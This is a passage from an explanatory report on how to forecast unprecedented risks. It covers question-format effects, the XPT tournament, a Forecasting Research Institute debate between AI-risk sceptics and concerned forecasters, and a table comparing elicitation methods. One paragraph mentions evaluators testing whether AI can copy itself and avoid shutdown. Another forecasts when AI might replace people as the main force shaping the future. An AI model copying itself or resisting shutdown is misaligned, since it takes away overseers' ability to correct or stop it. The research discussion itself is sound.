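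Whether people state a probability as odds or as a percentage matters most for small risks. In a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. The examples shown with the odds question may have caused part of the difference, and superforecasters are more used to both formats. But nobody had tested how much the format affected the estimates of superforecasters or subject experts, so someone quoting their estimates of extinction risk should want to see them in both.

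### Disagreement that survives debate

To help experts and superforecasters learn from each other, the XPT's organisers had them exchange arguments in teams for months and paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, and that the two groups differed most on AI.

Some participants later blamed the format. They had debated in written comments, and one recalled that replies usually took more than a week, by which time the question had faded from memory. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may have been unusually committed to their views.

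The institute removed several of these obstacles in a smaller project in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and had them read, talk by video and debate for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Their task was to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation).

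The sceptics' median probability of such a catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI, not because of the debate. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why they still disagreed. But the participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly, and people with milder views might have moved more.

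One of the best questions the Forecasting Research Institute found was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover dangerous abilities in AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of forecasters from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. An unlikely answer can change a forecast much more. In one of the institute's illustrations, a sceptic's estimate rises from 1% to 3.4% after an event that had seemed 20% likely.

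The two groups were closer on some questions than in their headline forecasts. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a broader set of disasters within the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. But the typical concerned participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the typical sceptic in 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of what had happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The groups therefore disagreed about which reference class to use, and evidence due by 2030 could not settle that dispute.

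A decision-maker can use these results even though the groups didn't converge, by testing a decision against both groups' estimates. For example, a measure that is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 1% is justified by the concerned group's estimate of 20% but not by the other group's 0.12%. Testing against both is better than averaging them, which would hide the disagreement. The plain average is 10% and averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 1.7%, but perhaps hardly anyone in either group believes either figure.

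The project also showed which evidence would be worth collecting. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views more than theoretical arguments would, while the concerned group cared more about progress in making AI do what its developers intend. Research that answers one group's question may therefore not change the other group's views. Since weeks of careful debate changed so little, a government that waits for experts to agree may have to wait until the outcome is known.

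### The procedures compared

Where no outcomes exist, the verdicts below rest on how the procedure works.

| Procedure | Error it addresses | Evidence from familiar questions | Evidence on unprecedented events | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds before a best guess | Ranges that are too narrow | 80% intervals contained the truth 68% of the time; the order of questions mattered little | No scored forecasts | Untested |
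| IDEA and other Delphi methods | Misread questions, unshared information, deference | Groups on the Great Barrier Reef went from 69% to 77% for 80% intervals, without a control group | Two experts in the malware study had misread the question; no outcomes to score | Carries over in part |
| Reasons against one's own forecast | Looking only for supporting evidence | Better calibration on general knowledge | No scored forecasts | Untested |
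| Event trees | Judging a complicated event all at once | Useful structure, but answers shift with the number of steps and alternatives | Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks located disagreements; no outcomes to score | Carries over in part |
| Probability for unlisted outcomes | Treating a list as complete | People gave missing causes 14% when they should have given 47% | Prevents a forecast of zero, but the right amount is unknown | Carries over in part |
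| Widening by past misses | Overconfidence | Past miss rates give the factor | Too small if the process has changed | Carries over in part |
| Cancelling events | Reliance on outdated forecasts | Montserrat's panel used them, without a comparison group | Kīlauea's staff revised their forecast within 15 hours | Carries over once someone notices the event |
| Asking in different words | Answers that depend on the question | Contradictions among volcanologists forecasting their own volcanoes | Dates for full automation 69 years apart | Carries over as a check, though it can't show which answer is right |
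| Structured disagreement | False consensus and hidden assumptions | Not tested separately | Little convergence on AI risk in the XPT or the 22-person project, but clearer reasons for the gap | Carries over in part |
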